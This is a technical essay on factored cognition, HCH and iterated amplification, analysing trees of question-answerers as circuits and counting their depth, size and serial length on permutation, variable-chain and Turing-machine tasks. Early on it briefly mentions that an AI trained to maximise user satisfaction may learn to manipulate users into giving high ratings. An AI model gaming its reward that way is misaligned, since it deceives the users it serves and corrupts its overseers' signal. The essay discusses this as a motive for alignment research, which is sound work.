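# Trees of people answering questions, read as circuits: how deep and how large they must be

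## How a tree of people answering questions can be read as a circuit

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by dividing the work among many people. Each person spends a short time on a small piece, sees little of the rest, and passes what they cannot settle to other people as smaller questions. Those people send back their answers, until the person who received the original question can reply. The people form a tree, with one person at the top, the people that person asked below, and so on down to people who answer without asking anyone. The idea developed in AI safety research in the second half of the 2010s, chiefly through Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and the research nonprofit Ought. Nobody knows whether all important kinds of thinking can be divided this way, and some researchers use "factored cognition" to mean the hypothesis that they can.

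The motive comes from machine learning, where training needs a person or program to judge how well a system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points to tasks where no such judge exists. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but no single person can take in enough to judge whether an AI is setting economic policy well. Designers then fall back on something they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system trained to maximize that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. A tree of people is another possible source of judgment. A sensible person's answer to a narrow question, given after a few minutes, is easy to collect, and a second person can check it. If a whole answer consists of such steps, any bad result has to come through steps that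 people endorsed. Steps that look fine one by one can still add up to a failure that nobody sees, but people can at least inspect the reasoning, which they cannot do with a large neural network.

In iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues propose, a human expert H answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model X. In the amplification step, H chooses subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. In the distillation step, X learns to give the combined system's answers directly, and the improved copies then help H with the next round. At first X answers at random, so H might as well be working alone. X then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided, H uses those to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these in turn. In a plain-language account, OpenAI describes the hoped-for result as an automated system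 that can do highly composite tasks despite starting with no direct training signal for them. Each round in effect adds one level to an imaginary tree of copies of H. Nobody plans to build this tree at full size with real people, but it defines what X is supposed to learn.

Christiano also described the tree with no limit on its size. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first published in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Readers asked how the process ever stops. One commenter pointed out that if Hugh hands every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which no one works on the question. The process does stop if Hugh passes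 on only questions that are smaller than his own, by some measure that cannot shrink forever. Christiano agreed that without such a condition the definition does not single out one system.

HCH has a weak and a strong version. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes who split questions, send the parts on and get answers back instantly. In strong HCH, the people can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. Christiano endorsed Zhu's account as reasonable. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) instead distinguishes the two by their messages, which are text of limited length in weak HCH but may contain pointers in strong HCH. Pointers are short references to data that a person can pass on without reading the data. On either account, people in weak HCH can learn from each other only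 through messages short enough to read.

### Gates and people

In theoretical computer science, a circuit is a loop-free network of simple computing elements. Yang's lecture slides, *Circuit Complexity*, give the standard definitions. Input nodes hold the bits of the problem. Each gate applies a fixed rule, such as AND, OR or NOT, to the values on its incoming wires, and one node holds the output. Fan-in is the number of wires entering a node, size is the total number of nodes, and depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

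Yang's example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The two bits are at the bottom of the drawing, and each is wired to both an OR gate and an AND gate. A NOT gate flips the result of the AND. At the top, a second AND gate combines the OR result with the flipped one, so the output is 1 when at least one bit is 1 but not both are. The drawing has six nodes, a fan-in of at most two and a depth of three.

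Every gate here feeds at most one other gate, so the circuit is a formula. In a general circuit, one gate's output can feed many gates. For example, two copies of the drawing, one above the other, compute the XOR of three bits with eight gates. The lower copy's output feeds both the OR and the first AND of the upper copy. In a formula, each of those gates needs its own lower copy, which brings the total to twelve gates.

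A plain tree of people is a formula in this sense. When two people need the same fact, each asks for it and two separate groups work it out, so a lot of work is duplicated when many questions overlap.

| Circuit | Tree of people | Where the comparison slips |
|---|---|---|
| Input node | A fact or passage that somebody reads | People also bring what they already know |
| Gate | A node: one person answering one question | A person can apply any rule that fits in the time |
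| Wire | An answer going up | An answer can be a paragraph, and the question carries information down |
| Fan-in | How many answers one person takes in | A person can choose the second question after seeing the first answer |
| Size | Number of nodes | Some nodes may need more than one worker |
| Depth | Levels of subquestions | Answers on one level may have to wait for each other |

Circuit theory normally uses a separate circuit for each length of input, and a circuit's size doesn't include the work of designing it. Yang shows that if there is no restriction on how the circuits are chosen, trivially small ones can "solve" certain problems that no computer program can solve, because the answers are built into the choice of circuit. People in a tree, however, aren't given a wiring diagram, so they need extra nodes to work out how to split the problem. A small formula for a task therefore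 shows that a small tree could do it if the people in the tree already knew how to split the problem.

Four limits describe a node: the minutes it has, the number of subquestions it may ask, the length of a message, and the amount of text it can read. Asking more questions means getting shorter answers or having less time to think about them. A person who reads 200 words a minute can read 3,000 words in 15 minutes if they do nothing else. Ten answers of 100 words each take five of those minutes, and ten answers of 300 words each take all 15.

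### From a single answer to a shared memory

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a series of designs, starting with the weakest. Each design may call at most n times on a worker H who has 15 minutes.

The first design gives the task to H and returns H's reply. This is a circuit with a single gate, and it can solve only what a person can solve in 15 minutes.

Iteration makes n calls to H in a row. Each worker sees the original problem, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. The matching circuit is a chain of n gates with depth n, the deepest and narrowest circuit that n gates can make. Whatever the earlier workers found out has to fit into a partial answer that the next worker has time to read.

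With recursion, H can ask further workers questions, and they can do the same. Ought illustrates this with the multiplication 351 × 5019, where one subquestion is 300 × 5019. The other subquestions could be 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Three people return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and the person at the top adds them to get 1,761,669. This tree is a formula with four nodes and one level below the top. When n has no bound, the design becomes HCH.

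Real workers raise a timing problem that gates do not have. If the clock runs while H waits for answers, the whole tree has to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, H gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the question to a fresh worker each time an answer comes back, with notes on the work so far. This roughly doubles the number of work sessions, since a tree of N questions needs N first workers and N − 1 replacements, one for each question that returns an answer to somebody (all but the top one).

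A budget limits the size of the tree but not its shape. Each person receives a number of calls, decides how many each subquestion may use, and gets back any that are left over. With a budget of 1,111 nodes and at most ten questions each, the people could fill three levels below the top, form a single chain 1,111 nodes long, or make some branches deep and others shallow.

None of this helps with a list of a million items, because nobody could state the problem to the first worker. With pointers, H can instead pass on a reference to the list, and only a worker who needs an item opens that part. In a circuit drawing, a pointer would be a thick bundle of wires that runs past a gate without entering it, though a better comparison is an address in a computer's memory. Pointers allow recursion or iteration to run any computer program. Ought sketches one proof, in which each worker carries out a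 single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and looks only at the current position on its tape.

Caching stores each answer and reuses it when the same question comes up again. This turns the formula back into a general circuit, because one output can now go to many askers. Ought treats caching as a way to save labor that does not extend what the system can do in principle. Caching saves more labor when combined with pointers. If H chose a step without opening a pointer, the same step is valid for anything the pointer might refer to, so a procedure for finding the length of one list also works for other lists.

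Ought's list also includes follow-up questions and workspaces that people can improve after they have replied. Here the circuit comparison begins to fit less well, because a change in one place makes other answers out of date and somebody has to decide what to redo first. In a progress update, Ought (2018) suggested that the question-answering system should eventually make these decisions too.

### Counting the people

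Suppose each person may ask up to k subquestions and the tree has d levels below the top. The levels hold at most 1, k, k², and so on up to k^d people, so the whole tree holds at most (k^(d+1) − 1)/(k − 1). If everyone asks 10 subquestions, about nine in ten people are on the bottom level.

The same rule gives the minimum depth a tree needs to read its material. If only the people at the bottom read a 100,000-word book, 500 words each, the tree needs 200 readers. When each person above them asks ten questions, two levels reach only 100 people, so the tree needs a third level. A library of a thousand such books needs six levels. The number of people grows in proportion to the amount of text, while depth grows very slowly.

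A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine a tree solving if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

If the person at the top counts as one of the ten levels, then d = 9 and the tree has 1,111,111,111 nodes. At a day each, that is about three million years of work. With ten levels below the top, it would be ten times as much. Size and depth alone don't determine the calendar time, which also depends on whether people send out their questions together or one at a time. If everyone sends out all ten questions at once, the answer can be ready in ten days. If everyone waits for each answer before framing the next question,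 no two people work at the same time, and the job takes the full three million years. The serial length, meaning the longest run of steps in which each has to wait for the one before, can be anything between these two extremes.

cousin_it was not convinced. One day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, the commenter wrote, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not reply in the thread. It is a good question, because the total amount of work hardly seems to be the obstacle. The people who made the historical discoveries spent years building up an understanding in their own heads. Nobody in the tree studies for longer than a day, so that understanding would have to exist as text, in pieces that a newcomer can put to use within hours. The billion people at the bottom also affect the top person's reply only through ten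 answers. Zhu takes up a similar case, in which people who know no calculus have to design a rocket. Zhu thinks that weak HCH would struggle, and that strong HCH might manage by storing the knowledge in its shared memory while the people serve as workers, much like ants in a colony. Zhu also admits to being unsure how that would go in detail.

Zhu estimates that a fairly bright person who knows only arithmetic would need two billion years of reflection to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The figure comes from multiplying guesses about how much faster cleverer people make progress, so it deserves little weight. If each person in a tree works for one day and asks ten questions, fitting in that much thought takes only 13 levels counting the top, three more than cousin_it's tree. Each added level multiplies the workforce by ten, so a tree can seem small if only its depth is given. Both estimates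 assume that a day of one person's thought achieves as much in a tree as a day of thought by a single long-lived thinker.

### The judgment to be matched

Theorists have also asked what such trees could do with no practical limit on their size. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up from 2020, Hubinger proved that weak HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and listed strong HCH as reaching every problem that a computer can decide. The proofs assume that the human, working alone, can reliably solve exactly those problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that this assumption fits people badly. People can solve small instances of problems that are hard in theory, and they cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is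 easy in theory. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, but people are constrained by a fixed amount of time and attention. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to count the actual levels and people in a tree.

A deep neural network is also a circuit, so it is a natural comparison for the tree. Its gates do arithmetic and are arranged in layers, and each gate's output typically feeds many gates in the next layer. In a tree without caching, each answer goes to only one node, and people can pass on only what they can put into words. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and they expect that a trained model may find shortcuts that look nothing like the tree. For example, a tree of people could play Go well, Zhu notes, by searching through an exponential number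 of continuations, whereas a trained network can evaluate a position in one pass through its layers. Zhu expects the tree to have more trouble with recognizing images, and more still with translation, where people follow regularities that they cannot break down further.

The question for each task is therefore how deep and how large a tree must be to match a judgment that a deep network makes compactly. If the tree is deep but small, people could run it. If it is exponentially large, it can still define the right answer, but only a trained model could approximate the tree. If nobody can say how the judgment splits into parts, adding people will not produce the tree.

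## Following a permutation many steps: levels, waiting and message length

A permutation σ of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to a different one of 64 places, like a fixed way of shuffling a 64-card deck. If σ sends 5 to 12, 12 to 40 and 40 to 3, then applying it three times takes 5 to 3, written σ³(5) = 3. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification by asking where an item x ends up after k applications of σ, for k from 2 to 63.

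A tree of people can find σᵏ(x), the position of x after k steps of the permutation σ, by repeatedly halving the number of steps. A person who has to find σ³²(x) asks where x is after 16 steps, gets the answer y, and then asks where y is after 16 more. If k is odd, one step is left over, so 33 steps become 16, 16 and 1. People at the bottom of the tree each look up a single step of σ. The task is simple enough that we can count every level, lookup and wait exactly.

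### What the 2018 experiment tested

The permutation task was one of five. In the other four, the model X had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks, find the distance between two points in a directed network, or find the label of a point's group. In all five, a hand-written program stood in for the human expert H. When the program needed a single fact, such as σ(5), it received the true value immediately. A second model learned to imitate the program and produced the training data for X, so the program was used little.

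X learned all five tasks without being given the correct answers to whole questions. It took modestly more training steps than a comparison model trained on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task (7,000 for permutations). These figures count different things, since a call shows how to split one question and combine the results, which is much easier to learn than where an item lands after 63 steps. If H were a person, amplification would save that person's time but increase the computing bill.

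X learned the powers in the expected order, starting with squares and cubes, then 4 to 7 steps, and so on up to the range from 32 to 63. At each level, H working with X was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because H needed several correct answers from X to give one correct answer itself. If X is right about 16 steps 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets two such questions both right about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues drew the training questions equally from the five ranges, because X had to be good at every subquestion H might ask.

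The program always split questions the right way, so the experiment didn't test whether people could find good splits for real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues point out. They add that running the splits directly, as a literal tree, would be inefficient in all five tasks. In the shortest-path task, a literal tree might never finish. To find the first step on a route, the program asks X for the first step, compares the answer with a random neighbor or another answer from X, and returns whichever seems better. The question never gets smaller, so the tree can keep growing forever, a problem a commenter had raised about HCH. Training still works because X always gives some answer, however poor, and each round can improve on it.

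### Thirty-two steps, one item at a time

For k = 32, the questions shrink from 32 steps to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which makes five levels below the top. The tree contains 31 people who split a question and 32 who look up one step, 63 in all.

The recursion is five levels deep, but its serial length is at least 32. Nobody can ask about the last 16 steps before learning where the first 16 end, and the same is true inside each half, so all 32 lookups happen one after another and no two people ever work at the same time. If T(k) is the waiting time for k steps, measured in lookups, then T(k) = 2T(k/2) and T(1) = 1, so T(32) = 32. If a fresh worker takes over whenever an answer comes back, as Ought prefers, the 63 questions need 63 + 62 = 125 work sessions, all in series.

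A plain relay does better, with each of 32 people looking up one step and passing on a note such as "the item is now 40, with 29 steps left". One person working alone, at five seconds a lookup, would finish all 32 steps in under three minutes.

Halving helps in training, where each round runs only one level of the tree and H needs two calls to X for a question about 32 steps. The calls have to run one after another, but that doesn't matter much, which Christiano and colleagues count as an advantage over organizing a team of people, because many tasks may be hard to do in parallel.

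A person who keeps notes can also sometimes stop early, because following a permutation always leads back to the starting item x eventually. In a random permutation of 64 items, the loop containing x is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 64, so half the time the path returns to x within 32 steps. The person then has the whole loop on paper and can read off the answer without further lookups. In the halving tree, each person sees only the endpoints of a few stretches and would usually miss the loop.

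### Sending the whole table

People can avoid most of the waiting by sending longer messages. Suppose each answer is a table that lists where all 64 items go. Naming one of 64 items takes six bits, so a table takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. A person who has the table for 16 steps can make the table for 32 by looking up each destination in the same table. Starting from σ, five doublings give the tables for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. That takes five serial steps and 5 × 64 = 320 lookups, ten times as many as before.

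How much time this saves depends on what is slow.

| Method for 32 steps | Lookups | Longest run of lookups | Work sessions in series | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, one item at a time | 32 | 32 | 125 | 6 bits |
| Relay, one item at a time | 32 | 32 | 32 | 6 bits and a count |
| Tables, one person per table | 320 | 320 | 5 | 384 bits |
| Tables, 64 people per table | 320 | 5 | 5 | 384 bits |

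If most of the delay comes from handing work to a new person, five people with tables are much faster than a relay of 32. If the lookups are slow, one person per table is the worst choice. Putting 64 people on each table, with one entry apiece, cuts the wait to five lookups, but they then need a shared place to collect the entries. The extra work is also less wasteful when there are many questions, because the last table gives the destination of all 64 items, which would take 64 × 32 = 2,048 lookups if people followed each item separately.

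A tree can also finish in about five rounds with short answers, but it needs far more lookups. The person at the top could ask at once where each of the 64 items goes in 16 steps, without waiting to learn which halfway point matters. If everyone below did the same and nobody shared answers, the tree would need 64⁵ lookups, or about 1.07 billion. With tables, one answer covers all 64 halfway points, so each person asks only one question.

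Theorists have studied this trade-off between waiting and message length since the 1980s, under the name of pointer chasing. Two players, Alice and Bob, each hold a private table that maps each of n items to one of the n items. Starting from item 1, they have to apply Alice's table, then Bob's, then Alice's again, for k steps. They can take turns announcing the current item, which takes k messages and about k log₂ n bits. Or Alice can send Bob her whole table, which takes one message and about n log₂ n bits. With 64 items and 32 steps, taking turns uses 192 bits in 32 messages, while sending the table uses 384 bits in one message, so doubling the bits removes nearly all the waiting.

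Using fewer messages takes far more communication when the tables are large and the walk is short. With a million items and ten steps, taking turns uses about 200 bits, while sending a whole table uses 20 million. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) proves that, for n items and k steps, k − 1 messages with Alice speaking first must carry at least on the order of n/k + k bits in total. In the example, using even one fewer message, nine instead of ten, requires at least on the order of 100,000 bits.

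The players also cannot save many bits by talking more often. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025), in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, proved that the players need at least on the order of k log(n/k) bits however many messages they exchange, so taking turns uses close to the fewest bits possible. They also found that once k is larger than about the square root of n, using one fewer message adds few bits. The 2018 task is well inside that range, since the square root of 64 is 8, which makes it an unusually favorable case for long messages.

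### Agents that each hold part of the input

In the permutation task, anyone can look up any entry of σ, but real work often starts with the material divided up, as when each person has one chapter of a book. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, analyzed such teams when every agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each of the w agents starts with an equal share of an input of length N. At each time step, an agent can write one token (a word or symbol) of its own reasoning, send one token to another agent or to all of them, or receive one.

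They draw the work as a graph with a point for each agent at each time step. Lines connect each point to the same agent's next step, or to another agent that receives its message. Size is the number of points, which is roughly the total number of tokens. Depth is the length of the longest path through reasoning steps and messages. It represents elapsed time, so it corresponds to serial length, not to levels of subquestions. Communication is the number of points that send a message.

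The most general result is conservation of size. A single agent can replace any team by imitating its members in turn and writing whose turn it is before each token, which increases the total size only by a constant factor. Depth therefore cannot be less than size divided by the number of agents, w, so a hundred agents can cut the wait to a hundredth at best. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a team cannot get faster without communicating more. If a fixed number of messages is enough for a task regardless of how many agents share the input, a single agent can do the task in a fixed number of steps.

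With people, the replacement would have to keep the whole input and everyone's messages in view, which factored cognition does not allow. But dividing up a task can still shorten the wait without reducing the total work. Consistent with this, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single language-model agents do better than teams on questions with several linked steps when both may use the same number of tokens for thinking. One of the team designs it tests requires a planner to split the question into independent subtasks for workers to solve in parallel, which is a poor fit when each step depends on the answer to the previous one.

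Rizvi-Martel and colleagues worked out the costs of three tasks, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Size | Depth | Communication | What they proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one stored item | w | constant | constant | All three |
| Track a state through N changes | N | N/w + log w | w | Size and communication, and depth except for the log w term |
| Follow k relations | wk | k | k | Communication, and depth to within a factor of log(N + k) |

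Finding an item takes constant time because a transformer can compare a query with everything in its input in one step. People have to read, so their time would grow with the length of each person's share, N/w. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that other kinds of agent would give different results, and that an agent with no limits on its computation would both search and track in constant time.

One example of state tracking is following five balls in five bins through a long list of swaps, each between two balls. Each agent takes a stretch of the list and works out its overall effect. Neighboring agents then combine their results in pairs until one result is left. For a list of 1,024 swaps, the formula gives 32 + 5 = 37 steps with 32 agents, compared with 1,024 for one agent. With 1,024 agents it gives 1 + 10 = 11, so most of the reduction comes from the first few dozen agents.

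An agent in the middle of the list does not know where the balls are when its stretch begins, so it has to report what its swaps would do to a ball in each of the five bins. This is the table method again. Five balls can be arranged in only 120 ways, so a single symbol can represent the result however long the list is. Under the theorem, a single symbol could also represent a whole table of 64 items, but the agents would then need an alphabet of 64! symbols, a 90-digit number. The theorem does not account for message length because it treats the set of possible states as fixed.

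### Following relations from agent to agent

A question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" requires two hops from fact to fact. In the method that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyze, a manager sends the current one-hop question to all the workers, the worker that has the fact replies, and the manager writes the next question. A question with k hops takes on the order of k steps. More workers can hold more facts, but in the worst case they do not shorten the wait. The total work also grows, because every worker searches at every hop.

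The proof uses a case in which two agents hold all the relevant facts and each hop leads from one to the other. Earlier work showed that the two must exchange on the order of k bits. Since an agent can send only about log(N + k) bits in one time step, the exchange takes at least on the order of k/log(N + k) steps.

This is consistent with the table method, which followed 32 steps in five, because everyone in the permutation task can consult σ, whereas here the facts are private until somebody sends them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also count one time step for each token in a message. By that count, a table of 64 entries takes 64 steps to send and five tables take 320, so following a single item for 32 hops is much faster. If a message of any length took only one step, their lower bound on depth would no longer hold, because one agent could send the other everything it knew.

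For a table of this size, people are closer to the second kind of clock. At 200 words a minute, reading 64 numbers takes about 20 seconds, which hardly matters in a 15-minute session. A table with a million entries would take more than 80 hours. A reader could save some time by starting before the whole message has arrived. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes language-model agents that pass on each step of their reasoning as they finish it, and reports gains in speed and quality. This would help less with doubling a table, because the next entry a person needs may be the last to arrive.

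Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried the methods on language models, mainly versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, usually with 100 runs per setting. They programmed the pattern of messages in advance, so the models never had to decide whom to ask. For the questions about relations, they used 50 names, 20 relations, up to 500 facts and between 4 and 20 hops, and gave each worker 20 facts. In the comparison method, eight agents each read all the facts and voted on the answer. Asking one hop at a time was generally more accurate than voting, and the difference grew with the number of hops, but voting was sometimes more accurate at four hops. The number of steps rose with the number of hops, as the theory predicts.

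They attribute the result at four hops to each extra round being another chance to fail. With 500 facts there are 25 workers, so a question with 20 hops needs 500 replies, of which 480 should be "Not Found". If one reply in a thousand were wrong and any mistake spoiled the answer, about 61% of the answers would be correct. Both Llama models date from 2024, and newer, stronger models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have to finish each hop before starting the next.

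The experiments give less support to the claim about faster state tracking. When the agents had to say whether a string of 16 to 512 bits had an odd number of ones, more communication did go with fewer steps in series, but at the highest levels the number of steps rose slightly again because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. In the ball task, with 4 to 12 swaps, the prompts have each worker start from the positions the previous worker left, and the manager copies the last worker's answer. The swaps therefore happen one after another, so the task can test accuracy but not whether dividing the list saves time.

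### Doubling inside a single network

A transformer's serial length is its number of layers, because the layers run one after another while all the positions in the text go through each layer at the same time. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies how many layers it takes to follow k hops through a string of letters. Each hop goes back to the last earlier appearance of the current letter, then moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second hop leads to c.

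They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough (the brackets mean rounding down). Every position first finds where one hop leads, then uses what other positions have found to work out where two hops lead, then four, doubling each time. Each position fills in one entry of a table, like one of the 64 people working on each table above. Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing, the number of layers has to grow with log k unless the network is very wide. In their experiments, networks with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six up to 16, matching the formula. A network with only one layer has to write out at least k tokens of reasoning or be very wide.

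Some questions have a tree structure without this kind of waiting. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) gives the example of finding the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest. Fifty people could look up the fifty mountains at once, because nobody's question depends on anyone else's answer. For questions like this, recursion depth and serial length increase together. Yehudai and colleagues proved that a transformer can answer any such question of depth L with L − 1 layers, solving one level of the tree in each layer. Under a standard assumption in circuit theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for all of them.

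A transformer with only two layers can also solve the problem if it writes one token of reasoning for each of the n points in the tree, but it has to write them one after another. Yehudai and colleagues also considered recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a limited memory forward. How much memory they need depends partly on the order in which the parts of the tree arrive. For a two-way branching tree, the memory needs to grow only with log n if the order is good, but may have to grow in proportion to n if it is bad.

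A network with enough layers for the doubling method still has to learn it. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates k permutations given in the input with k hidden ones that the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the answer when k is a power of two. But if all the training examples have the full length k, a broad class of learning methods that includes idealized gradient descent needs either data or computing time that grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter examples, with lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, makes the required data and computing time polynomial in k. The 2018 experiment had no hidden permutations, so this theorem does not apply to it directly. But both of its models had easy questions to learn from, and amplification needs them anyway, because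 H's subquestions are easier versions of the original.

Christiano and colleagues' X had six layers for reading the permutation and three for answering questions about it. Sanford and colleagues' formula gives seven layers for 63 hops, so X was probably deep enough to use doubling, although the tasks and networks differ in detail. The training setup also favored such a method, because X read each permutation once and then answered a batch of up to 64 questions about it. The 2018 paper does not report which method X learned. If X learned doubling, it worked with something like whole tables, even though the questions in the program it learned from each covered only one item.

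## Chained definitions and a simulated computer: answers needed more than once

People who follow a permutation by halving the steps need each answer only once, unless the path loops back. In another of the five tasks from 2018, many people need the same answer. The task comes with a table f, which turns two numbers from 1 to 8 into a third, and a list of 64 variables. The list gives the values of the first eight and defines each later variable using two earlier ones, as in x := f(y, z). To evaluate x, the program Christiano and colleagues wrote looks up the definition, asks for the values of y and z, and looks up f(y, z) in the table. If ten variables use y, a tree without sharing may work out y ten times, along with everything y depends on.

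The number of questions is largest when each variable uses the two just before it. Let Q(i) be the number of questions needed to find variable i's value, counting the question about i itself. For the first eight variables, Q(i) = 1. After that, Q(i) = 1 + Q(i − 1) + Q(i − 2), which gives 3, 5, 9, 15, 25 and so on. Each of these is twice a Fibonacci number, minus one. For the last variable, Q(64) = 2 × 591,286,729,879 − 1, or about 1.2 trillion.

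If everyone writes answers on a common sheet and checks it before asking, people have to work out only 58 values, because variables 1 to 6 never come up. A list of 64 variables can never require more than 64. At a minute per question, people using the sheet finish in about an hour, while the plain tree takes 2.2 million years of work. Sharing answers makes the tree smaller but doesn't reduce its depth, which is 56 levels either way.

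With sharing, the questions form a circuit with one gate per variable. The plain tree is the same circuit written as a formula, in which each gate appears once for every route to it from the top. There are two routes to variable 62, three to variable 61, five to variable 60 and about 226 billion to variable 9.

### Random definitions

Christiano and colleagues did not use this chain. They let each later variable use a random pair of earlier ones, and the tree is then tiny. Let E(i) be the expected number of questions for variable i. Each of the two references is equally likely to be any earlier variable, so for i above 8:

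E(i) = 1 + 2 × [E(1) + … + E(i − 1)] / (i − 1)

If we multiply the equation for E(i) by i − 1 and the equation for E(i + 1) by i, then subtract the first from the second, the long sum cancels and leaves i × E(i + 1) = (i + 1) × E(i) + 1. So (E(i) + 1)/i has the same value for every i from 9 on. Since E(9) = 3, that value is 4/9, which gives E(i) = 4i/9 − 1 and makes E(64) about 27.

The number is small because random references jump far back. Someone who starts at the last variable and keeps following one reference at random reaches a variable with a given value after about three steps on average, compared with up to 56 in the chain. About 14 of the 27 questions are about the eight given variables, so at least six on average are repeats, but setting up a sheet to avoid them would hardly be worth it.

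Christiano and colleagues remark that literal trees would be inefficient. Here that is true of the worst lists, but hardly of the random lists they drew, so their experiment gives little evidence about how well a trained model copes when questions overlap heavily. A tree nearly always works on random lists, and a designer who looked only at the worst case would reject it. But real definitions are not random. In a textbook, for example, new terms often build on the ones just before them, which is closer to the chain.

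### Asking for two values at once

The 1.2 trillion questions come from one way of splitting the chain, and people can avoid them without a shared sheet. The person at the top asks, "What are the values of variables 62 and 63?" The next person asks for variables 61 and 62, works out 63, and returns both 62 and 63. This continues down to variables 7 and 8, which the list gives. Nobody asks more than one question, so 57 people are enough. Each answer now takes six bits instead of three.

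When definitions refer to variables further back, an answer has to include more values. At worst it includes all 63 earlier values, which take 189 bits and are still easy to read. With a million variables, nobody could read such an answer, and people would need sharing, pointers or a better way to split the problem.

In theory, too, copying every shared gate can produce a larger tree than necessary. Yin and Zhao, in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, studied networks of sums and products that compute probabilities. Copying the shared gates of a deep network of this kind makes it exponentially larger. They proved that if a network for n variables has polynomial size, some tree of size n^O(log n) computes the same thing. To build the tree, they first rearrange the network so that its depth is only about log n, then copy the shared gates. For n = 1,000, leaving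 out constants, the tree has about 10³⁰ nodes, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ, but that is still far more than any workforce could handle. They also proved that some of these networks have no equivalent tree of polynomial size if the tree's depth must grow more slowly than log n.

The rearrangement relies on the algebra of sums and products. It uses extra quantities that describe how one gate's result changes with another's, much as the tables in the permutation task described what a stretch of steps does to every item. People answering questions in words have no general method of this kind, so somebody has to find a better way to split each task.

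### Simulating a computer one cell at a time

Hubinger's 2020 proofs about HCH, in which people simulate a Turing machine, involve the same choice between long messages and many questions. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a state from a fixed list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol there, changes state, and moves the head by at most one cell. It stops when it enters a state that means "accept" or "reject".

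In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a training method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human H has a strategy under which a perfectly trained model M always answers correctly. H has only polynomial time, but a call to M counts as a single step however hard the question is. Under amplification, a perfectly trained M answers every question exactly as H would with M's help, so M does what HCH would do.

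The simplest case is a machine whose tape fits in a message. H receives the state and the whole tape, carries out one step, and asks M what the machine will eventually answer from there. The next person does the same, until someone sees the machine stop and passes the answer back up the line. Nobody asks more than one question, so a run of T steps takes about T people. This covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input's length, however long it takes. The line can be extremely long. A machine with ten states and a tape of 20 cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 10 × 20 × 2²⁰, or about 210 million, possible configurations. It can run for up to that many steps before it must stop or repeat itself forever.

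A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, which nobody can read. Hubinger had first found a way around this for market making, a different training method in which one model predicts what H will conclude and another tries to change the prediction with arguments. A follow-up showed that the method also works for HCH without pointers. People ask two kinds of questions:

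- **State question i:** After i steps, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under the head?
- **Cell question (i, j):** After i steps, what symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (If j is negative, the cell is to the left.)

A person with state question i asks for the state and the symbol under the head after i − 1 steps, and for the symbols in the two neighboring cells. The machine's rule gives the new state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. The person can then tell which symbol ends up under the head.

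A person with cell question (i, j) asks state question i − 1 and uses the rule to find the head's movement h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now j places from the head was j + h places away one step earlier. If j + h = 0, the machine has just written in that cell, and the person already knows what it wrote. Otherwise, the person asks cell question (i − 1, j + h). At step 0, people can answer without asking anyone.

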